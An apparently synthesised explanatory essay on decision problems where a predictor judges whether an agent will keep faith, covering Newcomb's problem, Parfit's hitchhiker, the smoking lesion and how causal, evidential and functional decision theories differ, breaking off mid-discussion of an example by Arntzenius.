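# Decision Problems in Which a Judge Can Predict Whether an Agent Will Keep Faith

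## What is the problem of being judged by someone who can predict you?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. In many of its problems, the outcome depends partly on things that don't respond to what she is likely to do, such as the weather or a pair of dice. In a smaller group of problems, she faces a judge who predicts what she will do later and grants or withholds a benefit based on that prediction. The judge hopes she will do something that leaves her worse off, such as paying a debt that nobody can collect. If the judge trusts her, she already has the benefit when the time comes to pay, so paying looks like a pure loss. But a judge who could see that she would reason this way would not have trusted her. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about what such an agent should do.

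### A job interview

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a job interview in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. The candidate's demeanour, confident or shy, inclines the interviewer towards her or against her, and during the interview she can act boldly or timidly. If she has a confident demeanour, she gets the job, worth $100,000, however she acts. If she is shy and acts timidly, she gets nothing. If she is shy and acts boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which Soares counts as a loss of $10. A person who knows she is going to be timid has a shy demeanour, and a person who knows she is going to be bold has a confident one.

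Once she is in the room, the candidate can make a respectable argument for timidity, but being persuaded by it loses her the job. The argument is that the interviewer either already likes her or does not. If he does, she gets the job whether or not she is bold. If he does not, boldness will get her laughed at, and timidity will spare her that $10 embarrassment. So timidity is never worse and sometimes better. But a candidate who finds this convincing knows she is going to be timid, and therefore walked in looking shy. Only two of the four combinations of demeanour and conduct can occur. Either she is confident and bold and gets $100,000, or she is shy and timid and gets nothing. Soares observes that she would get the job if she precommitted to boldness by taking some step beforehand that bound her to act boldly.

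The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a similar but obviously flawed argument. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. The candidate's argument has no such obvious flaw, since acting boldly in the room does not change how she looked when she came through the door. Her look and her conduct go together because both depend on how she is inclined to decide.

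### A ride out of the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker is the best-known problem about keeping faith after the benefit has arrived. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city, but only if she agrees to give the driver $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver will have no way to enforce the agreement in the city, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether the agent should pay once she is safely in the city.

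The philosopher Derek Parfit told a milder version of the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver there is a stranger. The traveller himself proposes the deal, offering a "great reward" of unstated size if the stranger drives him home, where he can pay. Nobody is dying, but without the lift he will spend the night in the desert. The driver needs no special gift to read the traveller, who cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The traveller is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that he would break his promise once he was home, and the stranger can tell, so the stranger leaves him there.

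Parfit thinks the traveller cannot decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying.

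The later retellings make the story more precise. The ride is worth a million and costs a thousand, so it is clearly a good deal, and the driver is 99% accurate, so her error rate starts to matter. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, quotes a popular version in which the price is $100 and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist whom the story describes as extremely good at reading facial microexpressions. The driver is also perfectly selfish, which rules out the possibility that he would rescue the agent out of kindness even if she would not pay.

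### Two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. In the standard version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record predicts her choice and prepares the opaque box accordingly. He puts the million in it if he predicts that she will take only that box, and leaves it empty if he predicts that she will take both.

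The details vary slightly by author. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, and that he described the agent as having "enormous confidence" in the predictor without giving a percentage. They use 90% accuracy in their own calculations, while Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%. To keep the agent from evading prediction, Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if he foresees that she will leave her choice to a random event such as a coin toss.

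That proviso appears in a restatement that Nozick wrote for a magazine column. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974) printed Nozick's reactions to letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Five recommended some kind of cheating, 13 said the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four said that no such predictor could exist. Readers who write to a magazine are unlikely to be a representative sample, but the count shows that neither answer is a mistake people would correct after a moment's thought.

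### The common form

Strip away the scenery and each story has the same three steps:

1. The judge reads the agent and predicts what she will do.
2. The judge grants or withholds a benefit, whose value to the agent is *B*.
3. The agent acts unsupervised. She either keeps faith, at a cost *c*, or betrays.

In each problem, "keeping faith" means doing the costly act on which the judge's favour depends. The phrase is natural for paying the driver but a stretch for leaving $1,000 on a table. The table below shows what the agent gains in each case, relative to an agent who gets no benefit and bears no cost. For Newcomb's problem, this means subtracting the $1,000 that a two-boxer collects even when the opaque box is empty.

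| Problem | Keeping faith means | Benefit granted, agent keeps faith | Benefit granted, agent betrays | Benefit withheld, agent keeps faith | Benefit withheld, agent betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | acting boldly | $100,000 | $100,000 | −$10 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | paying the driver | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | no occasion to pay | $0 |
| Newcomb's problem | leaving the $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

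In the hitchhiker and box problems, *B* is $1,000,000 and *c* is $1,000, so an agent who gets the benefit and keeps faith ends with *B* − *c*, or $999,000. The interview fits less closely because the formal job offer comes after the candidate has acted, although in every possible case her demeanour has already settled whether she will get it. Boldness also leaves her worse off only when the interviewer is already against her, whereas the hitchhiker pays only when the driver has already helped.

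The hitchhiker also knows more when she acts than the agent in Newcomb's problem does, because she can see that she is in the city, while the agent cannot see whether the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares remove this difference with a variant from the writer Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if he predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. They regard one-boxing in this variant as precisely equivalent to paying the driver.

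### Acts, dispositions and policies

Much of the argument about these problems is over whether to evaluate acts or dispositions. An *act* is what the agent does on one occasion, such as handing over the money at the cash machine. A *disposition* is what she would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A hitchhiker left in the desert never gets the chance to refuse payment, but the driver left her there because of her disposition to refuse.

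A disposition also differs from a resolution that the agent happens to hold while the judge looks at her. Some of Gardner's correspondents said that if the predictor made his prediction while they were thinking the problem over, they would do their best to decide on one box, so that he could detect this. A few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented in Gardner's column that they gave the predictor too little credit. He predicts the choice itself, including any last-minute change of mind.

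A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she might see that the second box is full or that it is empty, and in either case she can leave the $1,000 or take it. That makes four policies: always leave it, always take it, leave it only if the second box is full, or leave it only if the second box is empty. The predictor needs to know only which act her policy assigns to seeing both boxes full, and he needs to know this even if she actually sees an empty box.

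To compare acts or policies with uncertain results, decision theorists use *expected utility*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, this comes to

EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ if *a*) × U(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ if *a*) × U(*o*₂) + …

where P stands for probability and U for utility, the value of an outcome to the agent. An act with a nine-in-ten chance of gaining $100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $200 has an expected value of $90 − $20, or $70. The dollar sums in these stories are a stand-in for utility, so nothing hangs on whether a second million would please the agent as much as the first.

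The rival theories interpret the "if" in the formula differently. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news, given what she already knows. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or someone models it accurately.

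### Why the encounter happens only once

People usually deal with each other more than once. If the driver and the hitchhiker live in the same town, a hitchhiker who refuses to pay will lose her next lift, and even a selfish agent has reason to keep faith when what she stands to lose later exceeds *c*. Schmidtz and Wright make this point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the same two people play many rounds, each can respond to how the other played last time, so self-interest is enough to explain why each cooperates as long as the other does. Parfit sets aside a similar case, the thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and is often wrong. The thief would have done better by being honest, but only because he is bad at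 pursuing his own interests. Parfit wants an example of an agent who never makes such mistakes and still does worse than a trustworthy one.

David Hume described what happens when there is no next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his story of two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain if they worked both fields together. But the farmer who gets help today will have no reason to give it tomorrow, his neighbour foresees this, and both lose their harvests. Experimenters study a simpler, related problem called the trust game. Suppose the first player can send $10, which a go-between triples, and the second player can then send back $20 or nothing. For the second player, *B* is $30 and *c* is $20. Both players gain if he sends back the $20, but once he has the $30, only his own character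 can give him a reason to do so.

Hume's farmer distrusts his neighbour on general grounds, because he assumes that neither has any kindness for the other. The driver in the desert can instead judge each hitchhiker individually. If a farmer's neighbour could likewise see that the farmer would help tomorrow, the farmer could get help today. The encyclopedia entry raises the obvious worry that, even when players can read each other's intentions, they may have no reason to expect a player to carry out an intention once ignoring it brings some benefit.

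Soares thinks people are read this way all the time, since faces, posture and habits reveal information about how a person decides. He knows at least two people who cannot hold down jobs and blame bad luck, and who believe each time that letting others down is their best option. Two acquaintances are weak evidence, and he grants that in many everyday cases this information hardly affects what anyone gets. He also notes that people mostly cope, helped by concern for their reputation and a sense of honour, which others commonly trace to repeated dealings in small tribes. He says one can argue that CDT handles repeated cases well enough, though he somewhat disagrees.

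The hitchhiker will never meet the driver again, and nobody else will hear what she did, so her reputation gives her no reason to pay. But guilt at cheating a rescuer would change the payoffs. If she would gladly give $1,000 to avoid feeling like a cheat, she loses nothing by paying. The cost *c* must therefore be what remains after counting guilt, pride and gratitude, and the problem is hard only when *c* is greater than zero.

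## Why does the judge treat a single exception as part of the agent's character?

A hitchhiker who always repays her friends might still plan to leave without paying the driver once she reaches the city. She may not think of herself as dishonest, since one lapse in a lifetime of fair dealing hardly seems enough to make her a cheat.

The driver needs to know only whether the passenger will pay $1,000 tonight, and someone who is honest except with drivers who can't collect will not pay. Her plan for these circumstances is part of her disposition, however rarely they arise. The rules "always keep faith" and "always keep faith, except this once" differ only in what they require on the occasion the driver is predicting. By the same logic, the driver can expect payment from a man who swindles everybody except people who rescue him.

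Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An agent who sees both boxes full may feel that she could take the extra $1,000 after all. They reply that, in 99 cases out of 100, an agent inclined to give in to that temptation finds the second box empty, so she loses the million before she can make her exception.

### Three routes from an act to a disposition

Someone who warns the hitchhiker that a single betrayal would show what she is like could mean three different things.

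The judge may be predicting the act itself. In the desert, the driver forecasts what the agent will do at the cash machine, without needing any view about how she treats other people. It is uncertain how accurately anyone could predict a person in this way. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that an accuracy of something like 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and surroundings, because her choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Nobody can build such a simulation today.

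A judge may instead infer the agent's type from something she did in the past. Suppose he is 90% confident that she is a reliable type, who betrays 1% of the time, and gives the remaining 10% to an unreliable type, who betrays half the time. Then he learns that she has betrayed someone. The chance that she was reliable and betrayed was 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance that she was unreliable and betrayed was 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. His confidence that she is reliable therefore falls to 0.009 ÷ 0.059, or about 15%. She would have to keep faith six times in a row to bring it back to 90%.

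The judge can make this inference only from a betrayal it knows about, and the hitchhiker's would come after the driver has decided. Her betrayal could affect only how later judges treat her, and a one-off encounter rules out that reputational motive. But a past act can also inform a present judgement when it was the same choice. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes an agent who has just swallowed a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. She sees $10 in a transparent box, next to an opaque box that holds $1,000 or nothing, and whatever she takes will go to her favourite charity. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he put money in today's opaque box only if she took just the opaque box yesterday. If she now thinks of taking both boxes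 just this once, she has good reason to suspect that she had the same thought yesterday.

Agents that run the same code are connected even more tightly. In the "mirror token trade" from *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, two agents made from one template can each give a token away or keep it. If one agent concludes that it had better keep its token whatever agents from its template do, the other reaches the same conclusion and keeps its token too, so neither can make an exception alone. Neal notes that a predictor could exploit this with an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, by running a duplicate on a faster machine in an identical artificial environment and seeing what it chose. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*, and they base their decision theory on it.

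The hitchhiker's defence is that one lapse would not prove her a cheat. That is a fair reply to a judge who infers her type from a past act, but the driver is predicting what she will do tonight. The driver can accept that she is honest on every other day of her life and still expect her to leave without paying.

### When keeping faith pays

How much an exception costs depends on how well the judge can detect it. Let *a* be the chance that the judge trusts an agent who would keep faith, and *f* the chance that the judge trusts one who would betray. An agent who keeps faith ends with *B* − *c* if the judge trusts her and nothing otherwise, so she can expect *a*(*B* − *c*). A betrayer keeps the whole benefit but gets it less often, so she can expect *fB*. Keeping faith therefore pays when

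*a*(*B* − *c*) > *fB*.

If the driver is 99% accurate about both kinds of hitchhiker, *a* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. Before the driver judges them, a hitchhiker who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and one who would refuse can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Whether it is rational to pay after reaching the city is a separate question.

Dividing both sides by *aB* turns the test into *f*/*a* < 1 − *c*/*B*, so only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters. A suspicious driver who picks up one in a hundred honest hitchhikers and one in a thousand dishonest ones still gives hitchhikers a reason to be honest.

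When the judge is equally accurate about both types, with accuracy *p*, *a* is *p* and *f* is 1 − *p*. The test then becomes

*p* > 1 / (2 − *c*/*B*).

The hitchhiker's threshold is 0.50025, barely above chance, because the ride is worth a thousand times its price. If the driver asked for $900,000, 90% of the ride's worth, the threshold would rise to about 0.91.

Newcomb's problem has a slightly higher threshold because a misjudged one-boxer still gives up the $1,000, whereas a misjudged hitchhiker pays nothing. One-boxers do better on average when *aB* − *c* > *fB*. For prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, this requires an accuracy above 0.5005, the figure Neal gives. The predictor must be more accurate when the prizes are closer in size. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses an opaque box that holds at most $10 and reports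 a threshold of 0.55, which matches the formula if the transparent box holds $1.

That paper's predictor reads a policy, which may include taking one box only some of the time. If the agent one-boxes with probability *q*, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *q*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*). At 99% accuracy, an agent who always one-boxes has a 99% chance of finding the box full. If she makes an exception one time in ten, the chance drops to 89.2%. Her losses and gains from betraying both grow in proportion to how often she does it, so if the losses are larger, they remain larger however rare the exception is.

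*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives a similar test for a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to betrayal, the other will notice with probability α and betray him in return. He expects β*b* − *c* if he cooperates and (1 − α)β*b* if he switches, so he does at least as well by cooperating when αβ*b* ≥ *c*. This is the Newcomb comparison with β in place of *a* and (1 − α)β in place of *f*. If he thinks the other player is 80% likely to cooperate and 50% likely to notice a switch, cooperating is worthwhile when *b* is at least 2.5 times *c*.

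### Judges who miss the exception

An agent with a single exception may look almost the same as an agent with none. Suppose a job is worth $100,000 to a candidate and will give her one safe opportunity to steal $5,000. In the notation above, *B* is $105,000 and *c* is the $5,000 that an honest employee leaves alone. The table shows what she can expect from three interviewers, using invented hiring odds.

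| Interviewer | Chance of hiring her if she would never steal (*a*) | Chance of hiring her if she would steal once (*f*) | She expects, if she would never steal | She expects, if she would steal once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the exception | 0.9 | 0.2 | $90,000 | $21,000 |
| Sees only general character | 0.9 | 0.9 | $90,000 | $94,500 |
| Sees the exception one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.83 | $90,000 | $87,150 |

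If a candidate faces a *fine* judge, who sees the exception, planning to steal loses her money unless the theft would bring in more than $350,000, enough to make up for the jobs she loses. A *coarse* judge sees only that she is an honest sort of person, which is nearly true, so he hires her as readily as anyone else and her exception earns her $4,500 on average. Betrayal can therefore be profitable when the judge is coarse, but he need not be very discerning to make it unprofitable. She does better without the exception once it lowers her chance of getting the job from 90% to less than about 86%, and an interviewer who notices it one time in ten is enough to do that.

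An impressive record does not prove that a judge can make fine distinctions between agents. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. He then imagines that the contestant has just begun her studies after a career in military intelligence. Cassandra might be right about 99% of philosophy students but have no skill at predicting the few who used to be intelligence officers. If the contestant thinks her background makes her unusual, she can't assume that Cassandra has a 99% chance of being right about her.

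Neal therefore counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if nothing the agent knows about herself would change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given what she chooses. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she could plausibly believe that she is in the unusual tenth of the population it can't read. At 99.99%, she would have to belong to a far smaller group, and having a clever argument for betrayal is poor evidence that she does. If earlier betrayers had the same argument, the judge's record already includes its predictions about them.

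A driver who reads faces well may still miss an exception that the hitchhiker has not yet thought of. Suppose she sincerely means to pay, but then someone in the city gives her an argument for refusing that she has never heard before. Her face could not have shown the driver a plan to refuse, because she had none, though it might have shown how easily such arguments sway her. A driver who detects only present lies would miss that susceptibility, so catching lies 99% of the time does not guarantee predicting payment 99% of the time.

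### The smoking lesion

The *smoking lesion* problem shows why an agent can't treat *a* and *f* as frequencies to be worked out by watching how the judge treats other people, as they have seemed so far. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and, separately, causes a fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

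The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. If nearly all smokers have the lesion and nearly all abstainers lack it, about 99% of abstainers escape the cancer and about 1% of smokers do. If those frequencies replace *a* and *f*, the calculation strongly favors giving up smoking. Yet almost everyone who discusses the case thinks the agent should smoke, because abstaining won't change whether she has the lesion.

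*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the problem as a diagram with arrows from the lesion to both smoking and cancer. It adds an arrow from smoking to cancer to allow for people whom smoking harms. The classic problem has no such arrow, and smoking and cancer are correlated only because they share a cause.

So the test's two rates need stricter definitions. *a* has to be the chance that the judge would trust this agent if she were disposed to keep faith, and *f* the chance if she were disposed to betray. For the lesion, the two are equal, because a smoker who became disposed to abstain would be as likely to get cancer as before. When *a* equals *f*, no sacrifice is worthwhile. The rates differ for the driver, because a hitchhiker who was disposed to pay would have looked different in the desert. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion*, a LessWrong post, says that Newcomb's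 predictor detects the disposition to take both boxes and responds to it, whereas the disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and merely accompanies a disposition to get cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with two offers that even a two-boxer can assess. If a causal decision theorist were offered a chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made his prediction, she would eagerly accept, because it would make the million more likely. If she were offered a chance to bind herself to abstain from smoking, she would refuse, because she would lose the pleasure and be no safer. Their argument shows that the two problems differ before the prediction, but it doesn't establish what she should do if she reaches the boxes without having bound herself.

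Ellery Eells thought the two problems were alike in a further way. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, he held that in both it is a mistake to infer from a common cause that the state of the world depends on the act. He thought the common cause can influence a rational agent only through her beliefs and desires. Someone with the lesion feels a craving, or "tickle", for cigarettes, and she learns the bad news about her health from that craving. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about her health, so even an agent who chooses by what her acts are evidence of can smoke. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*.

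The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that she can detect her own desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* questions the second assumption. Decision theory requires an agent to choose what is best given her desires, and she could do that without knowing what they are. Neal questions the first. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts about cancer, and the lesion affects which rule people use to decide. A craving would then not tell an agent, before she chose, whether she had the lesion. Eells had already answered this objection by arguing that all rational people use the same rule, but Neal points out that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades.

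Neal also argues that some predictors are much like lesions. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. A predictor there is 80% accurate, but the participants don't know how. The predictor might have seen the library's lending records, or everyone's bowling scores. If a participant resolves on her way to the boxes to take only one, that doesn't change her bowling score. Neal concludes that she should take both boxes against such a predictor, just as the agent with the lesion should smoke. One could object that if she had been a one-boxer from childhood, she might have read different books. But a resolution she makes today can't affect the prediction of a judge who relies on library records, any more than it can affect whether she has a lesion.

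### How common are these problems?

Soares maintains that most decisions involving other people are of this kind. He observes that people usually get to know a business partner or flatmate before choosing them. When he needed half a dozen team leaders at Google to approve a project, he pitched it to each one differently, based on how he expected them to decide. He thinks poker and Diplomacy reward players for controlling signals that people normally can't control. In his view, a traveller who knocks at a farmhouse on a rainy night after a breakdown is in a somewhat similar position to the agent in front of the boxes.

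Several philosophers have thought that such problems almost never occur. Neal quotes Ahmed's remark that Newcomb's problem is a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed makes an exception for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. José Luis Bermúdez rejected the real-life examples proposed so far and challenged the other side to describe one in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the beliefs it requires. Neal offers his category-based predictor as an answer, but concedes that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely anyone will ever set one up. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* requires only that the agent believe someone has predicted her choice, and a persuasive demonstration with paid actors might be enough to convince her.

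These authors mostly ask whether Newcomb's problem could occur with all its conditions met. Soares's claim is looser, and the lesion case shows a weakness in it. Information about people leaks constantly, but a leak that merely correlates with how they will act is not enough. His definition rightly requires that an agent who was going to act differently would have leaked different information, but not all of his examples meet this condition.

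The job interview meets this condition only because Soares assumes that a candidate who knows she will be bold looks confident. Real candidates may look confident because they don't mind being laughed at. If so, a nervous candidate who resolves to be bold will still look nervous, and will be laughed at. Trustworthiness raises the same difficulty. Suppose a person's values shape both how she acts and how she talks about other people, and her talk shapes whether they trust her. If she doesn't care about honesty but decides to keep faith in one deal, her conversation over the past year will still count against her. She would have to change her values to change how others see her, because a better decision on the day would come too late. Soares's two unreliable acquaintances fit this account as well as they fit his own. He grants that people can't suddenly become reliable, which suggests that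 the signals they give off are slow to follow their decisions.

Other signals follow a decision closely. Parfit's traveller would not blush if he meant to keep his promise. Capraro and Halpern suggest that guilt may give away a player who decides to betray, and they cite enlarged pupils as a known sign of deception. But they also point out that in everyday life a change of conduct affects how other people react later, and they think this partly explains people's sense of being visible. A person who keeps faith because of those later reactions is only protecting her reputation.

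Soares has good evidence that people judge each other's character all the time and are right more often than chance. He has much less evidence that their judgements would change if the person they were judging had decided differently. The cases that come closest to showing this are those where someone must state an intention face to face and lies badly, as Parfit's traveller does. A judge who relies on reputation, accent or group membership may be just as accurate on average, but still give an agent no credit for a new resolution.

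## What do causal and evidential decision theory tell the agent to do?

Suppose the judge predicts as accurately as in the stories, and would have predicted differently if the agent had been disposed differently. Evidentialists and causalists, the followers of EDT and CDT, still disagree about what she should do when faced with Newcomb's two boxes. But once a driver has brought her safely to the city, both think she should keep her $1,000.

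### Two formulas

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. They separate the things an act can causally influence from the things it can't. In Newcomb's problem, the act can't influence the contents of the opaque box, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Let *K* be a full description of everything the act can't influence. When *K* and the act *A* together settle what the agent gets, the formulas come to

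EDT: value of *A* = the sum, over every possible *K*, of P(*K* given *A*) × U(*A* and *K*)

CDT: value of *A* = the sum, over every possible *K*, of P(*K*) × U(*A* and *K*)

P(*K*) is how likely the agent currently thinks *K* is, and P(*K* given *A*) is how likely she would think it was if she learned that she was going to do *A*. Unlike a causalist, an evidentialist therefore treats her act as evidence about things it can't change. Both theories count the effects that an act does cause, such as a student doing better in an exam because she studied.

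### Newcomb's problem at 99%

An evidentialist judges each choice by what she would expect if she learned that she had made it. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and put the million inside, but if she takes both boxes, the chance that the million is there is only 1%.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

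She takes one box, as she would against any predictor more accurate than the 0.5005 threshold worked out earlier.

The calculation works only if she has some doubt about what she will do. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes gives taking one a probability of zero, so she can't work out how likely a full box is given that she takes one. They also point out that some refinements of EDT lead to two-boxing, including Eells's tickle defence and Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an agent choose an act she would still prefer once she was sure she would do it. The discussion below concerns EDT without these refinements.

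A causalist starts with her probability *p* that the box is full, and uses the same *p* for both acts.

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both, even if she expects to get little. If she knows that she is a causalist and that the predictor is good at identifying causalists, she will set *p* at about 0.01 and expect $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one.

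### The dominance argument

The causalist can reach the same answer without probabilities. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. One act *dominates* another when it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some.

Dominance arguments can mislead, as they misled the student who saw no point in studying. Arntzenius gives another example in *No Regrets* (2007). Harry thinks the Yankees are 90% likely to beat the Red Sox, and he must place one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet looks better either way. Yet on average it loses him 70 cents, while the Yankees bet gains him 70 cents. He should have divided the possibilities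 by who wins the game, because whether he wins his bet depends partly on which bet he places.

Causalists therefore apply dominance only to states that the act can't influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. Evidentialists will object that dominance should apply only if the act also gives no evidence about those states. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't settle the dispute, because each theory has its own version of the principle, depending on what the agent holds fixed when she imagines acting differently.

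The causalist needs a further argument to justify holding the contents fixed. Gallow offers one in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, based on a simpler case. An agent may take either the left box or the right box, which contain the same amount. A predictor put $100 in each if he foresaw that she would take the left one, and $10 in each if he foresaw that she would take the right one. She is certain that he predicted correctly. An evidentialist values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10, so she would pay up to $90 to take the left one. A causalist doesn't care which she takes.

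Gallow imagines a friend who can see inside the boxes. If both contain $100, the friend sees the evidentialist pay as much as $90 for the same $100 she could have had free by taking the other box. If both contain $10, the payment is just as pointless. Gallow's diagnosis is that the agent rightly becomes more confident that the left box contains $100 as she leans towards taking it, but mistakes this control over her own confidence for control over the money.

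The same friend, looking into Newcomb's opaque box, would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever was inside. An evidentialist can reply that the agent has to decide on the information she has, which doesn't include what the friend sees. That is a fair general rule, but it is awkward here, because she already knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes in either case.

### When both boxes are transparent

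In the version that Drescher published in 2006, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if he foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box behind on seeing the million. She now sees that both boxes are full.

Seeing inside the box changes the evidentialist's calculation. Before she looked, taking one box would have been evidence that it held the million. Now she knows the million is there whichever act she chooses. One box is worth $1,000,000 to her and both are worth $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she had seen an empty box, she would have compared $0 with $1,000 and again taken both. The causalist also takes both in either case, for the same reason as before.

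Arntzenius calls people who would take one box after seeing the contents "insane". Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour one-boxing here, accept that most people would disagree with them. But they think some philosophers who would take both boxes would also pay the driver, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest this is because people picture the money left in the box in one story and death in the desert in the other, or because cheating a rescuer seems wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor does not.

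Taking only the opaque box does not make someone an evidentialist. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that when he taught the original puzzle to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers turned out to accept EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They were impressed by the thought that a commitment to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there, which is a reason to be committed before the prediction.

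### The hitchhiker in the city

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is in the same position as the agent looking at two full boxes. If she is a causalist, she keeps the money because paying won't affect whether she was rescued. If she is an evidentialist, she also keeps it, because she is already standing in the city and paying would give her no further evidence about whether she was rescued. Either way, she compares $999,000 if she pays with $1,000,000 if she doesn't.

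In the desert, the evidentialist would welcome the news that she was going to pay, because drivers usually rescue people who will. But she can only promise there. By the time she can pay, she already knows she has been rescued, so paying is no longer evidence of anything good except that the driver will get the money.

If the hitchhiker understands her own theory, she foresees that she will refuse to pay, so, like Parfit's traveller, she can't honestly promise to pay even if she wants to. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a prize for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not she then drinks it. The hitchhiker has an excellent reason to intend to pay, but on either theory she has no reason to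 pay.

### The evidentialist's change of mind

Arntzenius thinks the evidentialist's change of mind counts against her theory. In his example, Mary must choose between taking an opaque box that contains either $10 or nothing and taking that box plus a second box containing $1. The predictor is 90% reliable. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone reads it and pays her. During that hour, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is no longer certain what she typed.

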